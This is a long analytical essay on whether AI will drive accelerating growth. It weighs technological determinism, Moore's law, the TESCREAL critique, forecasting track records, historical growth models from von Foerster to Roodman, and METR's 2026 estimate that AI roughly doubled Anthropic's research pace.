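Few people outside universities ever adopted the sociologists' view. The historian G. Pascal Zachary's essay *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) quotes Winner's observation from about 2001 that nearly everyone else thought people "must scramble to catch up" with technology. Zachary finds that nothing fundamental has changed since.

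His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video in October 2025 called "AI could wipe out the working class". Sanders warned that automation could destroy perhaps 100 million American jobs in ten years. Zachary thinks he treats AI as a force from outside society, and wonders whether this is "false consciousness", a term from Friedrich Engels for people who do not know what really moves them. He makes a similar point about President Biden's farewell address, which called for safeguards on AI. (Biden gave it on 15 January 2025, and Zachary dates it a year too late.)

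The charge that Sanders is a technological determinist goes too far. He expects AI to change society, but he also wants Congress to introduce a 32-hour week without loss of pay and to tax the wealthy more heavily. He is a determinist only about the danger, not the outcome, and even Zachary acknowledges that Sanders does not think people are prisoners of AI.

The early World Wide Web better shows how belief in inevitability can serve an interest. In the 1990s its promoters presented its spread as certain and good. According to Zachary, laws passed under President Clinton then largely freed web companies from taxes and from liability for harmful content. Legislators might have imposed more obligations on these companies if they had thought of the web as a set of businesses making choices.

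Leo Marx, an American historian, thought that the word "technology" itself encourages this mistake. In *Technology: The Emergence of a Hazardous Concept* (1997) he recalled that people in the early nineteenth century spoke of "the mechanic arts", which brought to mind particular craftsmen and tools. The phrase did not suit a railway, which included telegraph lines, investors, trained staff and a large company as well as locomotives and track. "Technology" filled the gap, but became common only in the twentieth century. Like Winner, he thought that so broad a word made it easy to treat technology as an agent. People say that technology changed a town, for example, and leave out the railway directors who decided where the line would run.

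"AI will eliminate jobs" also leaves out the people who decide. "Employers will dismiss people if AI does the work more cheaply" describes a decision, which a law or a trade union could affect. Fisher and Severini similarly complain that Suleyman turns technology into "a Promethean monolith" with its own fate. But the people who decide do not always have much choice, so Leo Marx's point improves the description without refuting the argument from competition.

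### Moore's law as a timetable

Vinge and Kurzweil both treated the steady improvement of chips as a trend that a forecaster could extend. Some of that steadiness came from people trying to keep to the trend. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, describes the law as a tool he designed to push engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel, which Moore helped to found, could not keep up the pace alone, because other companies made its materials and equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up "roadmaps", shared plans for the direction and timing of improvements.

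A shared timetable helps because the many steps of chipmaking depend on one another. A machine that prints finer lines is of little use until someone sells chemicals that can hold them. If everyone expects the next doubling in two years, each supplier can aim for that date, and each chipmaker must spend enough to keep up. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. Moore came to a similar view. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that the law became "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry".

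IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts two explanations for the pace of Moore's law. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, thinks the pace is inherent in the materials, so people could do little to change it. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the industry passed for itself. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort grew, which favours Brock's explanation, because companies would not have needed the extra effort if the materials alone set the pace.

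However, agreeing on a target does not ensure that an industry can meet it. The Computer History Museum's *1965* records that Moore slowed his forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years, so the target had to follow engineers' progress as well as guide it. Moore had also predicted that the cost per transistor would fall, and the industry wanted both trends to continue. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, the engineer Tsu-Jae King Liu, a member of Intel's board, says that the number of transistors on the most advanced chips still doubles about every two years, but that the cost of each transistor has recently risen.

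Moore's law is therefore weak evidence that technology develops by its own logic. It can still be a sound basis for a forecast, as long as companies keep paying for the next doubling and that doubling is physically possible.

### The ideologies behind AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. AGI is AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Their 2024 paper attributes the goal to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

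- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to extend their lives and abilities.
- **Extropianism:** people should settle space and become, or create, new kinds of minds.
- **Singularitarianism:** superhuman intelligence is coming fairly soon.
- **Cosmism:** a belief close to extropianism, with Russian roots.
- **Rationalism:** a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky and tries to improve human reasoning.
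- **Effective altruism:** people should use evidence to do the most good they can.
- **Longtermism:** effects on the distant future matter a great deal in ethics.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about a paper by Gebru and Torres, states the paper's thesis that the values behind AGI come from the eugenics movement of twentieth-century Britain and America. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that racist and other discriminatory attitudes survive among the people building AGI, and that these people talk of "safety" and benefiting humanity while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They would prefer engineers to build systems for defined tasks, such as translating speech, because engineers cannot properly test a system that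 is supposed to do everything.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan agrees that these movements share assumptions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect the future to become very strange very soon. An outsider would notice this similarity, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

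Brennan also thinks the real dispute is about facts. Whether someone puts AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within thirty years. That is true if the risk is large. But if the risk were one in a million, a longtermist might still put AI first for the sake of the trillions of people who could live in the future, and the dispute would then depend heavily on philosophy.

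The history of eugenics does not show whether AGI is possible or safe. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, which statisticians still use because they work. The paper's strongest argument is about testing, and it would be just as strong if Huxley had never written about eugenics.

### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini focus more on people's assumptions than on their motives. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and divide both transformationalists and sceptics by how certain they are.

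| Position | Belief about long-term change | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI will inevitably transform society. | Vinge, Kurzweil, Suleyman |
| Weak transformationalist | It probably will, but nobody can guarantee it. | Bostrom |
| Weak sceptic | Long-range forecasting is possible, but it points to slower growth. | Modis |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead. | The philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

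In 1983 Vinge wrote that the singularity was certain, even though nobody could predict how it would come about. Bostrom later said it would happen only if present trends continued and superintelligence was technically possible.

Everyone in the debate has to answer Fisher and Severini's three questions, at least by implication. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology. The philosopher John Searle said it cannot, while Bostrom noted that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. The second is how far ahead anyone can forecast. Acemoglu limits his forecast to ten years, while Kurzweil's account starts at the beginning of the universe. The third is what path technological growth will take. Fisher and Severini say this depends on how quickly innovations multiply compared with bottlenecks, the obstacles to further progress. If bottlenecks multiply faster,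 technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations multiply faster, each makes the next easier and growth explodes.

They conclude that science cannot prove any of these answers and that strong transformationalists need "a sort of faith in technology". Even AI researchers have explained their differences this way. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI, attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament and said he was "mildly depressed".

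Yet they underestimate how much of the debate AI's results can settle. In January 2025 they cited Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour would not do better than humans. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. This does not answer Searle, who doubted that a machine could understand anything, but a forecast of AI's effects depends on what AI can do. Also, not every transformationalist needs a law of history. Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion requires only that AI can improve AI and that the returns do not shrink too fast.

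Fisher and Severini's criticism of Bostrom's evidence is stronger. *Superintelligence* rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts instead. Bostrom ran the main survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Only 31% of the people they approached replied, and about 68% of the replies came from people at conferences that the survey's organisers had also run. People who attend a conference on AGI presumably think it is a serious possibility, so by relying on the survey Bostrom may have brought back the assumptions he had set aside.

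In the survey, the median respondent from the AGI conferences gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the median was 2050. Surveying conference attendees seems to have brought the date forward by about ten years, but not to have created the expectation itself. However, only 29 of the hundred most-cited researchers replied, and they may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

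### How belief can start a race

Belief in AGI can also change how soon it arrives. In Vinge's argument about rivalry, being first brings a real advantage. Fisher and Severini add that people need only believe that it does. Suppose one company expects AGI within ten years and thinks the first to build it will dominate the market. It raises money and hires researchers. A rival that had doubts takes the spending as a sign that the company knows something, and spends more to be safe. Governments then do the same. Fisher and Severini write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

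This view describes the effort behind a technology well, but not its success. Belief can attract funding for research and bring a possible invention forward, but it cannot make an impossible one work. Japan's fifth-generation computer project alarmed other governments in the early 1980s. Britain started its Alvey programme in response, and the American military began a programme called Strategic Computing, which cost about a billion dollars over ten years. None of the three countries built a machine that could reason like a person.

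### Whether believers make worse forecasts

An idea that comes from faith or profit can still be true, but its origin is a reason to check more carefully who produced the evidence and what they left out. The Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom", was also a Catholic priest, and some scientists distrusted his theory because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation from every part of the sky, which the theory could explain and its main rival could not, and after that Lemaître's religion no longer mattered to the argument.

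Self-interested motives are also too easy to find to show which forecast is right. An AI executive who predicts rapid progress may want investors, and a professor who dismisses the whole subject may be protecting a reputation. Andreessen, who invests in AI himself, has accused executives who predict disaster of wanting regulations that keep out competitors. Some people have also forecast against their interest. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. The company later dropped the demand.

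A better test is to compare forecasts with results, as Todd (2026) did for the previous eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting world events, underestimated progress most. AI experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies, who had the most to gain, were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Readers would have forecast well if they had expected whatever the executives promised within six months to take six to eighteen. Todd, who helped to found the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, has commitments of his own, but he also faulted himself for having expected slower progress.

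*AI 2027* overestimated the speed of AI progress, as its critics would expect. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed in their scenario. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, at which a year of predicted progress takes sixteen months. The bias is real but modest, and they published the figures themselves.

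Forecasts have also moved in both directions. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how experts expected AGI sooner after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, became more sceptical during 2025, and suddenly began to predict an intelligence explosion in early 2026. Neither the companies' need for money nor anyone's religious inheritance changed twice in those eighteen months. Fashion could have changed that quickly, so the reasons people gave for revising their forecasts matter.

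In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". Companies were training their models to use a web browser or a spreadsheet one skill at a time, which he thought would be unnecessary if the models could learn as people do. By November 2026, he had come to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) attributes much of the change to AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in the subject, in 88 hours.

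Patel ran the same podcast on both dates, so his commercial interest had hardly changed. Much of his outlook also stayed the same. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything and cannot edit his videos. He changed his mind about what follows if AI becomes very good at one narrow activity, AI research. Results were not the only influence on him. He had spent months debating the question, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was among those who helped him write the essay.

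A week later, Croxton (2026) also reported, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. But people who know the same results still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November, Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil had co-founded a company that aims to automate work, so his business interest would lead us to expect the higher forecast from him, but he gave the lower one.

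All these comparisons concern what AI can do, which tests can measure within months. Forecasters have made far fewer dated predictions about jobs, governments or everyday life, so there is not yet much evidence of whether believers or sceptics are better at judging the social effects of take-off.

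## Whether the long record of growth shows acceleration

To test whether growth accelerates, researchers have pieced together a record from estimates of world population and output over thousands of years. The most famous forecast from that record was that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, puts the actual population at about 8.3 billion and notes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling births.

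### A date for infinite population

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) begins with a population that has unlimited food and no enemies, so it grows exponentially: dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate (births minus deaths, per person per year). Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, as when fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so the population follows an S-curve. Von Foerster's group thought people were different because they can communicate and so form larger and larger coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may protect and feed its members better, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people. The group wrote this as a = a₀N¹ᐟᵏ, where a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data.

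The case k = 1 shows why such a population reaches infinity. The growth rate is a₀N, so dN/dt = a₀N². Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by a₀ every year. It must therefore reach zero, at which point N is infinite. If τ is the number of years left until then, N = 1/(a₀τ). For other values of k the solution is N = K/τᵏ, where K is another constant.

The group fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the twentieth century. The best fit was N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ⁰·⁹⁹, with infinity in the year 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7% on average. (The paper prints 0.445 as the share of the remaining time that each doubling takes, but its own general formula gives 0.50.)

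The fraction 0.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because the margin of error was more than five years each way. Von Foerster's paper contains other jokes, including a backwards run of the formula that puts the first human being 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

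| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Formula's growth rate | Real growth rate (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

Von Foerster's group wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. One day before the date when the formula's population becomes infinite, it gives 62 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each.

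In the 1960s the real population grew even faster than the formula implied and became larger than the formula's. Its growth rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, but the population itself stayed larger for another twenty years. In 1990 it was still larger, although it was growing much more slowly. This is probably why commentators disagree about when the formula failed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) says that the formula tracked the population closely until the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists a note he published in *Science* in 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appeared when the growth rate had been below the formula's for about a decade.

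According to *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the world population reached one billion in 1805, two billion in 1926, four billion in 1974 and eight billion in 2022. These doublings took 121, 48 and 48 years. If growth had been hyperbolic, the last doubling would have taken about half as long as the one before.

Population growth stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. Women had five on average in 1960 and have about 2.2 now. Cohen objects that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility" of this choice. That is true of the equation, but in the paper's last section von Foerster's group propose a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady, and calculate that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Births have since fallen from 32 to 16 a year per thousand people, almost exactly the cut they described, mostly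 without central control.

In October 2026 *Science* published Javier Birchenall's review of the paper. According to TechSpot's account of the debate, a close fit to past figures could not show that people would keep reproducing under the same conditions. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the paper's tone. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, wrote that von Foerster meant to show that extending a past trend is hopeless when people can adapt, and that people should limit their numbers before nature did. The paper's subtitle supports this reading, since it makes an infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. Whatever von Foerster intended, the formula fitted two thousand years of estimates to within 7% but did not indicate that its main assumption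 was about to fail.

### More people, more inventors

Von Foerster's group never explained how larger coalitions raise the growth rate. Three decades later, the economist Kremer (1993) supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He turned Kuznets's argument that larger populations contain more inventors into an equation. If each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, the growth rate of technology is gp, where p is the population and g is the research productivity of one person.

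Kremer's other assumption comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so more people on it means less output per head. When a new technique raises income above subsistence, the population grows until income falls back to subsistence. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, the population grows three times as fast as technology, at a rate of 3gp, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

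Kremer tested this with population estimates for 37 periods, starting with 125,000 early humans a million years ago. In his simplest regression, each extra billion people goes with an increase of 0.52 percentage points in the annual population growth rate, and population explains 92% of the variation in growth. Giving less weight to short periods, in which chance matters more, reduces this to 62%. Growth was below 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, about 0.04% from then until the year 1, and 0.07% from the year 1 to 1600.

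Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have been the most advanced by the time Columbus restored contact, and the Old World was. The Americas came next, with cities and elaborate calendars, then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island the last inhabitants died out about four thousand years after the sea isolated them. If size made no difference, there would be only a one in 24 chance that the four regions that still had people would rank in order of size.

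This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on any curve, but there are very few cases. The regions also differed in more than size. The Old World had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, so it might have led even with a smaller population.

Kremer's line has fitted the data poorly since he drew it. It implies that today's population should be growing by more than 4% a year, but the real rate is below 1%. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the link between population and growth. Kremer had expected something like this. In a fuller version of his model, income gradually rises above subsistence and people with high incomes choose to have fewer children, so growth eventually slows. His theory is therefore consistent with the slowdown, but only because he added an assumption that von Foerster's equation lacks.

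### Separate modes or a single curve

Robin Hanson, who later debated Yudkowsky about AI, proposed a different shape for long-run growth. The 2000 revision of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides history into periods of steady exponential growth. These resemble Henry Adams's phases, except that Hanson estimated their lengths from data. He used 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad DeLong.

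| Mode | Doubling time | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson let the modes overlap, so a new one could take over quickly or slowly. Farming competed with hunting for land and replaced it fairly abruptly. Industry and farming complemented each other, so that change was gradual. He estimated that industry would contribute more than half only from 2020.

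Hanson's curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But his model was bound to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. Its forecast that the industrial economy would come to double every 6.3 years, or grow by nearly 12% a year, also looks wrong. Hanson thought the world was already partway towards that rate, with a doubling time of about 15 years, but the latest doubling took 19 years.

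Hanson also considered a fourth mode. If it were faster than industry by the same factor as in earlier transitions, the economy would double every one to three weeks. (Another version of his abstract gives the doubling time in days.) To estimate when it might arrive, he counted doublings of the economy instead of years. If industry lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting had, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Measured in years, industry has hardly begun, since farming lasted more than six thousand. Two or three past transitions are too few to tell whether doublings or years are the right measure.

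In 2020 David Roodman returned to a single curve but treated the data's departures from it differently. In von Foerster's method, a plague moves one estimate below the curve and has no effect on later growth. In a real feedback loop, a plague would slow later growth, because fewer people would have fewer ideas. Roodman's model adds random shocks at every moment and carries each one forward, so a setback delays all later growth. The model also gives a range of likely outcomes for each date, which shows when history was surprising and makes it harder to defend a curve by calling every miss an accident.

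David Roodman fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BCE, and the fit implied that growth accelerates. Nineteenth-century growth was near the top of the model's predicted range, and growth in recent decades was near the bottom. In the median forecast, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman did not expect that to happen, but he took the result as evidence that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the same kind of equations could produce a collapse. In his article for Open Philanthropy, he pointed out that earlier slowdowns had ended in a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, but he thought it impossible to be sure whether the present one would.

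The model's shocks are independent, but the fall in births was a lasting change that spread from country to country. Decades of disappointing growth are less surprising if they have a single cause, and a forecast that treats them as a series of unrelated setbacks will predict a pickup in growth too early.

### One set of old estimates

The studies agree partly because they use the same numbers. Kremer took most of his population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, whose output estimates economists use most, relied heavily on the same atlas for the centuries before 1500. DeLong (1998) combined Kremer's population figures with Maddison's incomes, and Hanson then used DeLong's series.

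DeLong had no income records for early centuries. Hanson explains that DeLong inferred income from population growth, assuming that people multiply faster when they are better off. Because his early output figures are derived from population figures, they cannot independently confirm that output accelerated.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for most of history are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or stayed slow and uneven until a single jump around 1800. Much of the curves' apparent success comes from the centuries around the industrial revolution, when growth certainly sped up.

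Kremer had shown that random errors in the data would make the relationship he found between population size and growth harder to detect. If the estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. A bias shared among historians would be more serious, but he thought McEvedy and Jones expected population to rise after a great invention and then level off, which would bias their estimates against his finding.

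Kremer's own table gives Garfinkel some support. Population grew by about 0.12% a year in the last millennium BCE but by only 0.04% in the first millennium CE, when there were more people. Over longer periods, growth did rise with population, but by less than the proportional increase Kremer's equation predicts. The average population between the years 1 and 1600 was more than ten times that of the preceding ten thousand years, but the growth rate was only twice as high. Kremer's statistical tests for a break in 1800 were also inconclusive. They detected no break in the full record, but did detect one when the record stopped in 1960.

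*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* takes a position between the two. It plots 1/N, the inverse of population, against time, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line falling to zero. The line for 1700 to 2000 reaches zero in 2030, close to von Foerster's date of 2026. Before about 1700, growth was faster than exponential but followed a much flatter line, which would have reached zero only in 3130. The slope became about four times steeper around 1693, which the paper attributes to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. If that is right, nobody could have predicted 2026 from the early record, although von Foerster's group calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years.

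Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, also dates the break to 1700, using world output. His method can only place the break in a year that has an output estimate, and few years before 1820 have one, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Growth was certainly much faster after the industrial revolution than before, and faster among farmers than among hunters. The data are too poor to show that it sped up steadily within the farming age. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes two readings of the record, one of continuous acceleration and the other of a shift to a fundamentally new mode of growth. The difference matters for AI because a law of acceleration would give some reason to expect faster growth whatever the next technology is, while if growth rose in a jump, we would need a particular cause to expect another.

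### Ideas that get harder to find

Kremer's simplest model assumes that a person today is as likely to have a useful idea as a person with the same income was a thousand years ago, and that the idea raises technology by the same percentage. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, tests this for modern research. It measures research productivity by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers, adjusted for changes in their pay. In the United States, research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity has grown no faster. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41, halving roughly every thirteen years. The paper finds similar falls in research on crop yields and medicine.

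America has had to keep doubling its research effort to maintain the same rate of growth. This helps explain why growth stayed steady for so long while the number of scientists rose quickly. It also means growth will slow if the supply of researchers stops growing.

Population growth can accelerate even if ideas become harder to find, as Kremer showed with an equation from Charles Jones. Suppose again that land accounts for a third of output. Doubling the level of technology then eventually supports eight times as many people, and so eight times as many inventors. If the doubling also makes ideas twice as hard to find, technology still grows four times as fast. Growth stops accelerating only if each doubling makes ideas at least eight times as hard to find.

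Bloom and colleagues' figures are close to that limit. American productivity has a little more than tripled since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, which is an eight- or ninefold fall for each doubling. If ideas had always become harder to find at this rate, population growth would hardly have accelerated. But Kremer considered a third a generous estimate of land's share, and a smaller share would let the population respond more strongly. It is also doubtful that the rate in twentieth-century America applies to inventions as early as the plough.

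### A broken loop

In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. The last link broke when families with rising incomes began to have fewer children and to spend more on each one. Until then, a better harvest had meant more surviving children, some of whom became inventors. Machines such as tractors took over much of the work that extra people would have done, but they raised output without producing new ideas. Rich countries made up some of the loss by training a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share cannot rise indefinitely.

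Machines that do research could restore the link. Output would pay for computers, the computers would produce ideas, and the ideas would raise output, without the twenty-five years it takes for a new human researcher to grow up. Tom Davidson makes a related argument in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, at which output doubles in under three years. In ordinary growth models, each extra machine adds less output because there are too few workers to use it. If AI can replace the workers, more capital produces more output, which pays for still more capital.

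The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife edge". If returns to the inputs that people can accumulate are even slightly diminishing, growth eventually slows to an ordinary rate, whereas slightly increasing returns make output accelerate towards infinity. Because the models assume full automation, labour drops out of the equation and explosive growth follows almost automatically.

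The objection is a fair warning about precision, because nobody can measure returns accurately enough to say which side of the threshold a future economy would be on. It applies at least as much to forecasts of constant growth, as Roodman's argument about steady growth implies. The disagreement is about whether some input, such as energy, land or work that only people can do, would remain scarce. The earlier model of AI feedback has a similar threshold.

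The long record partly supports this argument. Growth stopped accelerating at about the time when extra output stopped producing extra people, as we would expect if the loop was real. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is also some evidence that more people produce more technology. But the record contains only one such break, and much else changed in the same decades. For instance, rich countries had finished moving most of their workers off farms, and postwar reconstruction was over.

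The historical data cannot show whether computers can replace human researchers, or how many it would take, because every researcher in the data was human. The data also cannot be used to date an AI take-off, since Roodman's 2047 comes from a curve that includes no AI. If machines revive the loop, the timing will depend on when they can do research and how quickly companies can build more of them.

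Davidson also offers an argument that needs no theory of growth. Growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons that people understand poorly, so they should give some probability to its speeding up again. This argument applies whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps, but it supports only a modest probability for any particular century. If growth sped up in jumps, there have been about two in ten thousand years.

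If machines restore the feedback loop, the change should be visible in the growth rate before it is visible in the size of the economy. Population growth fell below the rate implied by von Foerster's curve about twenty years before the population itself fell below the curve. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, slower than in the 1960s, so the record does not yet show a new acceleration.

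## Whether AI has the feedback loop that earlier machines lacked

Machines helped make other machines long before computers. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, and the coal fuelled more engines. James Watt's engine needed a more accurate cylinder than most workshops could make. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson supplied one, using a machine he had developed from his method for boring cannon. The next year, one of Watt's first commercial engines was blowing air into Wilkinson's furnace, which made more iron. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay's lathes cut screws precise enough to use in better lathes.

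People still had to come up with the ideas for improving earlier machines. Pumps raised coal output, but James Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate chamber. Computers came closer to having this feedback loop. Since about the 1980s, engineers have relied on software to lay out chips that are too complex to draw by hand, so each generation of computers has helped to design the next. Moore's law did not speed up as a result. The software drafted and checked the designs, but people still decided what to try.

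AI would differ in kind from earlier machines if it did the inventing as well as the making, and it could reach that point gradually. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range from people doing almost all of the research to AI doing all of it. One of his early examples is a 2022 system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, an operation that AI models perform constantly. AI therefore already had a small part in the feedback loop, and in 2026 researchers tried to measure how large that part had become.

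### Anthropic's pace of research

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, made the most direct attempt to find out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

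| Calculation | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| The same, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

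A faster pace shows a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, outsiders cannot examine most of the reasoning behind these judgements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

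In a public document in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

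Some readers of the November assessment proposed other causes, such as Anthropic releasing a much larger model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If this is right, progress still accelerated, but by less.

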